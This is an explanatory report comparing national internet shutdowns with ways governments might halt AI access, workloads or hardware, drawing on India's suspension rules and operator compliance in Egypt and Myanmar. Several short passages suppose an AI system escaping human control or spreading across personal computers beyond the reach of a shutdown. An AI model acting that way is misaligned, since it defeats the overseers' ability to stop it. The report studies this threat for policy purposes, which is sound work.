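# What national internet shutdowns show about whether governments could halt AI computing

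## What are internet shutdowns, and what would halting AI computing mean?

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of particular online services, that an authority orders or causes for a population or an area. Governments have imposed shutdowns during wars, protests, elections and school exams. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the shutdown researcher Zach Rosson, treats Egypt's 2011 shutdown as the first notable case. Hundreds more have followed, leaving a long record of who gave the orders, whether companies obeyed, how fast the networks went down and what happened next.

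Governments have no record of that length for halting AI computing, although some researchers think they may one day need to stop AI systems quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the example of a data centre running an AI system that has escaped human control, or one that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. Because there is so little direct experience of halting AI, internet shutdowns are an obvious comparison. They show what happens when a state tells private companies to turn off digital infrastructure that millions of people use.

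One large reason for caution is that an internet shutdown cuts communication but leaves the computers at either end powered. An emergency halt of AI may need to stop the computers themselves.

### The forms a shutdown takes

The broadest form of shutdown is a full blackout, which cuts both mobile and fixed connections, as happened across Afghanistan for two days in September 2025. A narrower form cuts only mobile internet, as Sudan's authorities did nationwide during part of the 2025 exam period. Where most people go online by phone, a mobile cut is close to a full blackout for households, while offices and banks with fixed lines stay connected.

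Throttling keeps the connection up but slows it until it is useless. Togo's government did this every day from 9 am to midnight between July 1 and September 5, 2025. A platform block stops particular services, usually social media and messaging apps, while the rest of the network keeps working. Nepal blocked 26 such services on September 4, 2025 and lifted the block under pressure four days later.

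The most elaborate form is a closed network with an exemption list. Domestic services keep working, but only users or services that the authority has approved can reach the global internet. North Korea is the extreme case. According to Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that tracks shutdowns, nearly everyone there is limited to a state-run intranet, while a small elite and some academic institutions can use the global internet. Iran has moved in this direction, with layered shutdowns that push people off the global internet and onto a censored national one. A government with a working closed network can cut foreign traffic without also cutting off its own banks, so a shutdown does much less damage at home.

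### How often it happens

Two organisations keep global counts of internet shutdowns. One is Access Now, which compiles its count with #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 366 groups opposed to shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar, with 95, and India, with 65, accounted for about half the 2025 total. Armed conflict was the leading trigger, with 125 cases.

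The other count comes from the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* gives the Internet Society's total as 916 events in 61 countries over those seven years, including 404 regional shutdowns in India. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 70.8 percent of the shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4 percent ended within 30 days. National shutdowns were even shorter. The longest lasted 102 days, though the Internet Society reports that Iran's 2026 blackout has since passed that. By contrast, half of the platform blocks still in force had already run for more than 900 days.

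The two totals count different things, so they can differ widely. For 2025, the Internet Society lists 59 exam-related shutdowns and Access Now lists 11. Access Now tries to count decisions, so a policy of cutting the internet throughout an exam season is one shutdown, however many mornings the network goes down. Its six entries for exam-related shutdowns in Iraq in 2025 cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 that affected only the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society appears to come much closer to counting each cut separately.

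Access Now's and the Internet Society's totals also differ because they count platform blocks differently. Access Now counts a continuing block again every year, reasoning that leaders choose each year to keep it. Under the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*, a block counts only if it is national and affects one of the country's ten most popular web services. Access Now also counts outages caused by cyberattacks, fuel embargoes and airstrikes on power stations. The Internet Society's rules exclude malicious activity, though its trend report includes a 523-day cut in Yemen that it attributes to Houthi fighters sabotaging fibre-optic cables.

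Both totals are probably too low, and the undercount varies by country. India's count looks high partly because courts there have required authorities to publish their shutdown orders. In Myanmar, Access Now thinks the army has imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented. The undercount is starkest for Russia. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* lists 17 domestic shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, but also reports emerging information that the real number of disruptions ran from hundreds into the thousands.

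Access Now's unit is more useful for judging whether a government can switch something off, because it approximates a decision by someone in power. However, both datasets include only disruptions that took effect. Access Now requires a disruption to have lasted more than an hour, and the Internet Society requires that people lost access. An order that every company ignored, or that engineers could not carry out, would not be recorded. The counts therefore show that governments often succeed in disrupting the internet, but not how often they try and fail.

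### How a country connects

A phone sends data by radio to a nearby mast, which passes it into the mobile company's network. If the data is going to a website abroad, the company sends it to an international gateway, where domestic lines meet the cables that leave the country. Home and office connections follow much the same path through an internet provider. Shutdown orders usually go to the companies that run these networks, which are called operators.

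Data needs a route as well as cables to reach a network. Every network on the internet holds blocks of numerical addresses, and its routers announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can deliver to. The neighbours pass these announcements on until routers all over the world have a path. Routers exchange the announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. If an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet loses the path to those addresses, and traffic can't reach them even though every cable is intact. An engineer can withdraw and restore the announcements from a keyboard.

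A gateway is an example of a control point, a place where one action stops many users or machines. Countries differ greatly in how many they have. Schneier and Rosson point out that a shutdown is easy where there is a single mobile provider, or only two fibre cables to the rest of the world, but would be hard to enforce in the United States, where the network is large and has many parts. Some countries' main control points are abroad. The Central African Republic gets its connection through Cameroon, and when Cameroon's internet failed for most of a day in October 2025, the Central African Republic's failed too. The cause may have been deliberate tampering.

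Satellite internet weakens a government's ability to cut access through local operators. A Starlink dish connects to a satellite without using the local operator or its gateway, so an authority has to target the dishes, the permits or the radio signal instead. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024.

### Training, inference and weights

The two main kinds of AI computing are training and inference. Training produces or improves a model. Software feeds the model huge quantities of data and keeps adjusting the numbers inside it, called the model weights, until its output gets better. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do inference, whether or not the original developer approves.

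The difference in scale matters a great deal for a halt. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work. Running that same model can take only a few. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive. (Serving millions of customers at once takes far more hardware than this, but a single working copy does not.)

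Most of the hardware sits in AI data centres, which are large buildings full of chips, cooling equipment and fast internal links, with a heavy electricity supply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies and cloud providers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Barnett notes that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. In this respect, a government might find AI easier to stop than the internet, because it would be dealing with a limited number of buildings, each with an owner and a power feed, while an internet shutdown has to reach millions of phones.

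The distinction between training and inference is less clear in practice. The same chips can often do both, so an outsider needs some form of monitoring to tell which they are doing. Developers also get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer, a method that the *International AI Safety Report* describes as widespread. Barnett worries that a model able to do AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. If so, a ban on training would leave much of the problem in place.

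### Three depths of an AI halt

An access halt cuts users off from a model. One took place on June 12, 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, and required the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. The control point was the company's own serving system, the software and machines through which customers reach a model.

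A workload halt ends a given computation and lets other work on the same machines continue. The best example so far is a proposal by Barnett, under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let people keep using existing models that are not themselves dangerous. Such a halt depends on being able to see what the chips are doing.

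A machine halt switches the hardware off. Barnett presents it as a last resort for rival states that do not trust each other's monitoring. Each state would power down or disconnect its chips and let the other side's inspectors check. This kind of halt requires the least insight into the software but does the most collateral damage, because every useful job on those chips stops too. The closest precedents are China and Kazakhstan forcing cryptocurrency miners to turn off their machines.

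Internet shutdowns all fall at the shallow end of these three depths. A platform block is very nearly an access halt, since users lose the service while the servers keep running. Even a full internet blackout leaves the electricity on. The shutdown record is therefore fairly direct evidence about access halts and weaker evidence about workload halts. On its own it provides little evidence about machine halts, so the mining cases are important there.

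### Six points of comparison

The same six points apply to a shutdown and to an AI halt, though the answers may differ a lot.

| Point | Internet shutdown | AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may order the cut, and under what law? | Who may order a halt to a model, a training run or a data centre? |
| Compliance | Do network operators obey? | Do AI developers, cloud companies and data-centre owners obey? |
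| Speed | How long does it take from the order to the loss of service? | How long does it take to end access, computation or power? |
| Leakage | How much traffic remains, and who finds a way round? | Which copies and which chips keep running? |
| Cost | What do people, firms and the state lose? | What do the users and services that rely on AI lose? |
| Restoration | When does service return, and how completely? | What must someone show before a restart, and to whom? |

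The comparison is probably most likely to mislead when it comes to leakage. In a shutdown, leakage consists of residual connectivity, which is the share of normal traffic or reachable networks that remains, and circumvention, which is people keeping or regaining access by routes the authority did not permit. A government that wants to keep a crowd from organising may be satisfied with stopping 95 percent of traffic, but stopping 95 percent of AI computing could still be a failure. Barnett argues that a large enough absolute quantity of untracked chips could undermine restraint even if authorities could see most of the world's supply. A single copied set of model weights can also be run again wherever a few suitable chips are free.

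How easily a dangerous AI system could be stopped also depends on where it is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an operator can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. But it says this works only if people spot the danger in time, can trace it to machines within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward technically to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centres, but are unsure whether it would be feasible at all once a system had spread widely across personal computers.

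Restoration gets less attention than it should. The Internet Society marks a shutdown as over when traffic is back to at least 80 percent of its earlier level. That rule is sensible for a network, where the aim is to return to normal, but after an AI halt, normal operation may be what worried the government. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that Anthropic's models came back in stages, after the company had trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block the demonstrated way around their safeguards. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven had binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified when it may restart.

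## Who can order an internet shutdown, and what limits that power?

Legal limits on internet shutdowns vary widely between countries. India's published rules specify which officials may order a shutdown and how long it can last. The United States has a 1934 emergency statute that may or may not cover the internet. Many other governments cut access and never admit it. India is the most useful case to study in detail because its rules are specific and its officials use them often, so we can compare the law with practice.

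### India's suspension rules

Before 2017, Indian officials cut the internet under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power that lets a magistrate issue urgent orders to prevent disorder. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* required an order from a more senior official, the home secretary of the central government or of a state. A home secretary is the senior civil servant responsible for policing and public order.

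The Telegraph Act of 1885 also required the order to be based on a public emergency or the interest of public safety, but the act does not define a public emergency. When the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, a committee of India's parliament, asked about a definition, a Home Ministry official replied that the telecoms department administered the act and would have to search it.

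The rules let officials act quickly. In "unavoidable circumstances" an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank may sign in place of the home secretary, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends it, in writing or by secure electronic message, to a contact whom each operator has appointed to receive such orders. No judge takes part. Everyone knows in advance who may sign an order and who must act on it, which is probably the feature of the Indian system most worth copying for other emergency stops, including a halt to a data centre.

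The 2017 rules placed only weak limits on shutdown orders. A review committee of three senior civil servants had five working days to record whether an order complied with the Telegraph Act, but the rules gave it no power to cancel the order. They also set no maximum length and did not require officials to publish anything.

### The Anuradha Bhasin judgment

In August 2019 the Indian government withdrew Jammu and Kashmir's special constitutional status and imposed a communications blackout there. Anuradha Bhasin, who said she had been unable to publish her newspaper for two months, challenged the restrictions. The Supreme Court of India (2020) decided her case, *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, on January 10, 2020.

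The judges held that the constitution protects free speech and trade carried on over the internet, but did not decide whether people have a right to internet access as such. A shutdown therefore has to pass a proportionality test. It must pursue a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of reaching it. No equally effective measure can be less restrictive, and the harm to people's rights must not be out of proportion. A complete suspension is lawful only if it is "necessary" and "unavoidable".

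The court then filled some of the gaps in the 2017 rules. It prohibited indefinite suspensions, told officials to publish every order so that people could challenge it, and required the review committee to review each continuing shutdown within seven working days of the previous review.

The court's remedy was much weaker than its reasoning. The judges did not order the government to restore service. They had not seen all the orders, and the government's lawyer told them that danger to public safety remained. He also said that blocking only social media was not feasible, but the court replied that the state should have tried to find out whether it was. The court instead told officials to review their orders, revoke any unlawful ones, and consider allowing access to government websites, hospital services and limited online banking.

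The press-freedom organisation CPJ reported that on January 14, four days after the ruling, the authorities partly restored mobile internet in a handful of districts, where phones could reach only the websites of essential services such as banks and government agencies. The ruling may well have hastened this, but the government had already told the court that it was considering relaxing restrictions and had lifted them in some places. Four months later, people in Jammu and Kashmir went back to the Supreme Court of India because the government was still limiting mobile internet to 2G speed. The court referred the question to a special committee and suggested that the Home Ministry's top civil servant sit on it.

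### What the 2024 rules changed

In November 2020, the government capped each order at 15 days. It later replaced the whole scheme with the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, which the Department of Telecommunications issued under a new Telecommunications Act instead of the Victorian-era one.

| | 2017 rules | Supreme Court, 2020 | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Home secretary, or an authorised officer subject to confirmation within 24 hours | No change | No change |
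| Publication | Not required | Required | Required, with reasons |
| Maximum length | None | No indefinite orders | 15 days per order |
| Alternatives | Not mentioned | Officials must use the least restrictive measure | Officials must first consider other reasonable means |
| Review | Once, within five working days | Again every seven working days | Once per order, within five days |
| Cancellation | Reviewers only record findings | Officials must revoke unlawful orders | Reviewers may set an order aside |

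On paper this is an improvement, especially the power to set an order aside. But the cap applies to each order, not to the whole shutdown, and the rules don't stop a home secretary from signing a new order when the old one runs out. The rules also require officials to publish each order but set no deadline, so an order can appear after service has returned, when it is of little use to someone who wanted to contest it. SFLC.in, a legal services organisation that campaigns against shutdowns and challenges them in court, had pointed out the missing deadline before the government finalised the text, in its *Comments on the draft Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, 2024*.

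A separate law covers the blocking of individual services. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court dismissed a challenge by the messaging company Telegram to a temporary block. According to Saxena (2026), in *S.69A IT Act Empowers Centre To Block Entire Intermediary Platform*, the court held that section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block a whole platform, not just particular content on it. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers that reading defensible on the statute's text but objects that the judgment gives no principle for limiting this power.

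### How far Indian officials follow the rules

Indian governments have complied poorly with the duty to publish shutdown orders. India recorded 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. Jammu and Kashmir, the subject of the Supreme Court's ruling, did publish suspension orders but withheld the results of its reviews. The Wire's *Internet Curbs in J&K* quotes the judges telling the government that review orders are "not meant to be kept in a cupboard". ThePrint reported that in February 2024, four years after the Bhasin judgment, the court still gave only a provisional opinion that officials had to publish the review orders.

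Shutdown orders in India have become more precise, but their justifications are still vague. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* examined orders from Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 and found that they cited the right rule, specified the area by radius or cell tower, and distinguished 2G from faster data. They still justified the shutdowns with the same vague references to "anti-national elements" and misuse of social media as in earlier years, and people often obtained the orders only through leaks or information requests, or after they had expired. SFLC.in also found that in December 2025 authorities in the state of Assam cut off two districts under the 2017 rules, which had not been in force for 13 months.

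It is hard to tell whether the reviews have any effect, because nobody in the central government keeps track of them. Delhi had no review committee when the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology took evidence in 2020. The telecoms department did not know which other states lacked one, or whether any committee had ever overturned an order. The parliamentarians wanted retired judges and members of the public to join the reviews. Officials answered that the law secretary on each state committee is normally a serving judge on secondment, who brings a neutral view. That is a fair point, but the other two members, including the chair, who is the state's most senior civil servant, work for the same government that wants the shutdown.

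Evidence from Jammu and Kashmir also suggests that the emergency route had become the normal one. The administration there told the Standing Committee that it had issued 93 orders since the Bhasin judgment. Of these, 76 confirmed directions that a more junior officer had already given, so the internet was usually off before a home secretary considered the matter.

The easiest way for a government to get around a time limit is to keep renewing the order. After violence broke out in Manipur in May 2023, the state government renewed its shutdown every five days and, according to SFLC.in, copied the same justification into each order. During a protest in Delhi over a leaked exam paper in July 2026, the central government issued six orders in seven days suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the protest site, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around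 Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026).

SFLC.in asked the Delhi High Court to quash the six orders, as Jha reported in *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar*. It argued that they disclosed no emergency and gave no reason why a blanket shutdown was necessary. The court never ruled on these arguments. The education minister resigned, the protesters went home, the government restored service, and SFLC.in withdrew its petition two days after the resignation. By October a new petition had reached the Supreme Court. Thapliyal (2026), in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*, describes a shutdown during another protest in central Delhi. It had a radius of four kilometres and covered about seven times the area of the earlier one.

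This timing problem is likely to recur wherever courts are the main check on shutdowns. The Delhi suspensions ended within ten days, and few courts can decide a contested national security case that quickly. A government can therefore carry out the shutdowns it wants even if courts reject its argument in principle.

### The uncertain American power

American law has no equivalent of the Indian rules. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications, and most scholars who have written about an internet "kill switch" conclude that the section would allow one. But West argues in *Building Cyber Walls* that the president lacks a clear and assured power to force a shutdown alone. West was a US Army lawyer working at US Cyber Command when the article appeared in 2021.

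West does not oppose such a power. The article is mostly about a massive cyberattack, in which the government might need to isolate infected computers or parts of the network quickly. West worries that a president would use the old statute anyway, and that doubts about its scope would almost certainly make the response worse. West would prefer Congress to pass a new law, and favours a national quarantine scheme over a single centralised switch.

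Vague authority can slow officials down in an emergency, but it can also let a president claim far more power than Congress intended. Declared national emergencies in the United States also tend to outlast their causes. West counted 35 still in force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and put their average length at nearly ten years. A shutdown power that depended only on a declaration of emergency might therefore not be temporary.

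### Shutdowns without a public order

In much of the world, governments publish no shutdown order that anyone could dispute. Rosson and Anthonio counted 64 shutdowns linked to protests and political instability in 2025. Outside India, where the law requires publication, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of them. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety. A government that does not acknowledge a shutdown never has to name the official who decided on it, the law that allowed it or the date it will end.

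Recent shutdowns in Iran and Tanzania were among the worst. Iran's authorities answered mass protests in January 2026 with a national blackout. By February 12, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was still investigating more than 11,000 other cases. In Tanzania, a five-day nationwide blackout began on October 29, 2025, amid protests over an election, and police shot protesters during it. Neither country's laws kept its shutdown short or narrow, and the people best placed to object were offline.

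Courts in some places have ruled against shutdowns. The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful in 2025. According to SFLC.in, courts in Pakistan, Kenya and Indonesia have also struck down blanket suspensions. In Kenya, a group of bloggers, lawyers and rights organisations has challenged four shutdowns before the High Court, hoping to set a precedent for the rest of Africa. Lawmakers in Bangladesh have proposed banning shutdowns altogether.

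These rulings matter for compensation and future cases, but there is little sign that they lead to service being restored. In the best-documented attempt, the Kashmir litigation led to a list of permitted websites after more than five months offline, and mobile data then stayed slow for many more months. A court would probably need the power to suspend a shutdown order within hours to help the people affected much.

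### How an emergency power became routine

School exams are the clearest case of an emergency power turning into an ordinary administrative tool. Exams are highly predictable, and the danger is that some students will cheat. Yet Iraq's authorities repeatedly cut off the whole country's internet during the 2025 exam periods. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps every exam season, and Kenya has blocked Telegram during its national secondary school exams three years in a row. Syria's exam shutdowns began under the Assad regime and continued after it fell, which suggests that the practice depends more on the administration than on any particular ruler.

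India seems to have drifted the same way. A media report cited by the Standing Committee counted 518 government shutdowns between January 2012 and March 2021. Maheshwari and Daka give 428 for 2020 to 2024. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added together, but both show that shutdowns happen many times a year. There is no official total to check them against. Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023) reports that the telecoms department sees no need for a central database because officials now have to publish their orders. Many states do not publish them, so the published orders cannot replace a database.

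The law alone does not explain how often officials use the power. Kerala, under the same national rules as other states, told the parliamentarians that it had not ordered a single shutdown since 2017. Bihar reported three episodes in about two years, each confined to one district and none longer than five days. Jammu and Kashmir had 93 orders. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in security, since Jammu and Kashmir has a long-running insurgency and Kerala does not. But officials everywhere have an incentive to overuse the power. An official who orders an unnecessary shutdown faces no penalty under the 2024 rules, and other people bear the financial cost, while an official who leaves the network on before a riot may have to explain the decision for years.

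### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

There is a reasonable case for shutdowns. Rumours and calls to violence can spread through messaging apps faster than police can respond, and a short local shutdown might give people time to calm down. Bihar's representative told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that shutdowns involve a trade-off between citizens' rights and public order. He argued that if the state always protected those rights in full, it would sometimes be unable to take the steps needed to control a dangerous situation. Bihar tries to limit the harm. Its procedure allows a request for a shutdown only if there is no other way to stop the messages, and it exempts banking, railways and government networks. The telecoms department added that phone calls and text messages keep working during an internet suspension.

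That last point weakens the case somewhat, because people can also spread rumours by phone or text. The bigger problem is that the government has never checked whether shutdowns work. Neither the telecoms department nor the Home Ministry had studied the link between shutdowns and communal riots. The parliamentarians pointed out that such riots also happened before India had the internet. In 2021 they concluded that there was no empirical proof that shutdowns control unrest, and recommended a thorough study. The department replied that the internet's benefits have to be balanced against its misuse by "anti-social elements", and that it had not studied the economic impact. In its 2023 report, the Standing Committee called this attitude indifferent and asked again for a study.

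There is some evidence that shutdowns backfire. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, told the parliamentarians about research by Jan Rydzak, who found that shutdowns do not pacify protests and often encourage violent collective action. The proposed explanation is plausible, since a peaceful march takes much more communication to organise than a riot, so a shutdown may hinder the march more. But such findings are hard to interpret because governments tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble. Places with shutdowns would probably see more violence even if the shutdowns helped. The committee also heard about the research from an advocacy group that opposes shutdowns. The finding is a reason to doubt the official case for shutdowns, but it is not conclusive evidence against it.

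A government could easily draw the wrong lesson from a single case, such as the Delhi protest of July 2026. The protest had been running for almost four weeks before the first suspension order, continued through all six orders, and ended when the minister resigned. An official could still say that the shutdown had prevented violence, and nobody could prove otherwise.

Any fair test would also have to count state violence. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 shutdowns in 2025, more than a fifth of the total, coincided with grave human rights abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes. This doesn't show that the shutdowns caused the abuses, and many of them took place in war zones where abuses would have happened anyway. But a shutdown can add to the danger directly. In January 2025 the Myanmar army's local forces cut internet and phone lines in Tamu township while the army was bombing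 nearby towns. An aid worker there said people had learned to run for the shelters whenever the signal dropped.

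## Why do network operators obey, and when do they refuse?

A shutdown order usually takes effect only when someone at a telecoms company carries it out. Operators have commercial reasons to resist, since a shutdown cuts their revenue and angers customers. In the best-documented cases they still obeyed within hours, mostly because they could have lost their licence or seen their local staff imprisoned if they had refused.

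### From the ministry to the engineer

The fullest account of how a shutdown order reaches network operators comes from Egypt. *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution* (Ramadan 2018), written for the Egyptian rights group AFTE, uses court papers and leaked security files to trace the order. On January 20, 2011, five days before planned protests against President Hosni Mubarak, a committee of ministers agreed to cut communications and left the timing to the interior minister, Habib al-Adly. He sent his instructions to an "emergency room", a group of ministries, security agencies, the telecoms regulator and the phone companies, whose own engineers then carried out the cuts.

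The emergency room first cut communications during a strike in April 2008. In October 2010 it practised blocking websites and switching off mobile service in an area, a city or the whole country. When this test exposed gaps in the plan for slowing down a website, the companies promised to look for a technical fix. By 2011 the companies had helped to build the system used to send them the order.

Inside a company, the order goes to the network operations centre, the control room from which engineers run the network. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015) explains that managers there try to control the shutdown so that they can restore service quickly. They turn off the automatic systems that would otherwise treat the shutdown as a fault and work around it. To cut mobile service in one region, they can deactivate its masts remotely. A government may therefore need only a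 few people at each company to cooperate.

A company can check an order's form much more easily than its justification. Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran a mobile network in Myanmar, required orders in writing and assessed each one for its legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights. Vodafone's Egyptian subsidiary received some orders by phone and kept recordings of the calls. But neither company could verify a claim that national security was at stake. Egypt's telecoms law made this especially hard because it defined national security largely by listing the agencies responsible for it. According to the Global Network Initiative, a body through which technology companies and rights groups set standards on free expression and privacy, judges had almost no oversight of how the regulator used its powers.

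### What a company risks by refusing

The most obvious risk for an operator that refuses is losing its licence. A telecoms company can't move its masts and cables to another country, and in early 2011 Vodafone reportedly had more than 28 million subscribers in Egypt. Ramadan quotes Article 82 of the Egyptian law, under which anyone who defies a national security summons faces imprisonment. The court must also suspend the licence until the offender obeys, so a company could not pay a fine and keep operating.

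Local employees face the criminal penalties and threats of violence, while the executives who set company policy may be safe in London or Oslo. Vodafone had about 6,000 employees in Egypt, most of them Egyptian. Marsden's *Corporate Responsibilities in Times of Civil Unrest* (2011) reports that Vodafone had left the Global Network Initiative two years earlier for this reason. Vodafone argued that the group's leading companies, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, could oppose governments more easily because they had fewer people and less equipment in the countries concerned.

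If the state or its allies hold most of a network operator's shares, they can replace a manager who hesitates to obey, without going to court or revoking a licence. This happened in Iran in January 2026.

The state may also be able to act without the company. After the Egyptian shutdown, Vodafone said that the authorities could have closed its network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore (*Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt*, Converge Digest, 2011). If that was true, refusing would have achieved little and might have left customers offline for longer. Marsden thinks the quick return of service supports Vodafone's claim. That is fairly weak evidence, though, because nobody knows how long a shutdown by the authorities would have lasted. Vodafone also had a strong interest in making the claim.

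Governments differ in how much of a shutdown they can carry out without operators' help. Iran's government controlled some parts of the internet directly but needed the mobile operator Irancell to switch off its own network, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026). Similarly, officials who can cut a data centre's power need the owner's help less than officials who want to stop one particular computation.

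### Vodafone in Egypt

Hatem Dweidar, the head of Vodafone Egypt, said that Egyptian security officials summoned the mobile companies on January 23, 2011 and told them they would have to suspend service, according to Egypt Independent's *Vodafone “given orders to suspend service 2 days before 25 January protests”*. On January 25, Vodafone received an order to cut service in Tahrir Square, the centre of the protests in Cairo. It asked the other two mobile operators, Mobinil and Etisalat, whether they had received the same order, and cut service after learning that they had.

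On January 28 officials phoned with a wider order covering Cairo, Alexandria, Suez and Daqahliya. Vodafone said that day that the authorities had the right to issue such an order and "we are obliged to comply with ...", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011). Dweidar says the operators also asked the government to tell the public that the suspension had a legal basis, but it left them to take the blame. Vodafone restored voice calls the next morning and data on February 2.

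The government then made the operators send texts that its officials had written, including one calling on "honest and loyal men" to confront "traitors and criminals". Customers did not get their own text service back until February 6. Marsden notes that Vodafone complained publicly only on February 3, after repeated questions from the Associated Press. By then it had refused to let the last message, about a march in support of Mubarak, go out under its name, and had limited how many people received it.

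It is unclear how hard Vodafone resisted the shutdown itself. Ramadan cites an interview with a British newspaper in which Dweidar said that Vodafone was the last network to disconnect, and gave in only after armed men raided its headquarters, arrested three engineers and beat one of them. Ramy Raouf, a digital-rights researcher, came to a much less flattering conclusion after collecting testimony from 11 employees of private telecoms companies. Staff had received warnings between January 18 and 20 that text messages and 3G might be shut off from January 25, and technical teams had received emailed instructions on how to prepare.

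Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can prepare for a limited cut and still balk at a blackout. Dweidar had a strong motive to emphasise coercion once Mubarak had fallen. But the warnings and the January 23 meeting are evidence against Marsden's view that events surprised Vodafone.

The courts did not penalise the companies for obeying. In May 2011 an administrative court fined Mubarak, his prime minister and al-Adly a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds. It cleared the operators, finding that they had to carry out even an illegal order or risk losing their licences or facing criminal penalties. In March 2018 a higher court cancelled the fines, ruling that the shutdown had protected national security. Refusing the order could have led to prison, so companies elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it is safer to obey and let judges decide later whether an order was legal.

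### Telenor in Myanmar

Critics of Vodafone thought it had given in too easily. Salil Tripathi of the Institute for Human Rights and Business argued in the institute's *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011) that pointing to a government order was no longer a good enough defence. He suggested, in recommendations Marsden reproduces, that a company ask for written instructions and reasons, argue its case, explain the legal basis to customers, warn them in advance, and consider leaving the country. Telenor did much of this in Myanmar a decade later, so its experience is a useful test of the advice.

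The Myanmar army seized power on February 1, 2021. Before dawn, soldiers entered telecoms companies and ordered technicians at gunpoint to turn off the internet. The soldiers also cut wires with wire cutters without knowing what the wires did, according to *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald. Telenor had set up a crisis team in late January, but it was of little help against armed soldiers. Telenor's chief executive, Sigve Brekke, later said in NewsInEnglish.no's *Drama for Telenor in Myanmar* (2021) that the company had shut down part of its network under orders. Service returned the same day.

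Telenor then published the orders it received, which are listed in its *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022*. The authorities ordered Facebook blocked on February 4, and Twitter and Instagram the next day. On February 6 they ordered every mobile operator to shut down data nationwide, citing the telecoms law, fake news, national stability and the public interest, according to Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021). Telenor restored data a day later, on the ministry's instructions. The list includes seven more blocking orders from February 9 to 14, all open-ended.

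Telenor stopped publishing its list of orders from Myanmar's authorities on February 14. The company, which employed 747 people in the country in 2020 (NDTV, 2021), says it was "made clear" that further disclosures could have serious consequences for people's safety. It continued to assess each order internally, but outsiders could no longer see what the authorities were demanding.

Open protest did not restore service either. When mobile data was shut off across the country on March 15, Telenor complained to the regulator and said the network should stay open at all times. Mobile data was still off a month later. The process Tripathi recommended gave the public two weeks of unusually good information, but there is little sign that it kept anyone online.

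Telenor did resist the authorities' demand that all operators activate equipment for intercepting communications. It considered this unacceptable because the equipment was subject to Norwegian and EU sanctions. As of February 16, 2022, more than a year after the coup, it still had not activated the equipment. But it had also decided to leave Myanmar, and in July 2021 it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group for $105 million, $55 million of it spread over five years.

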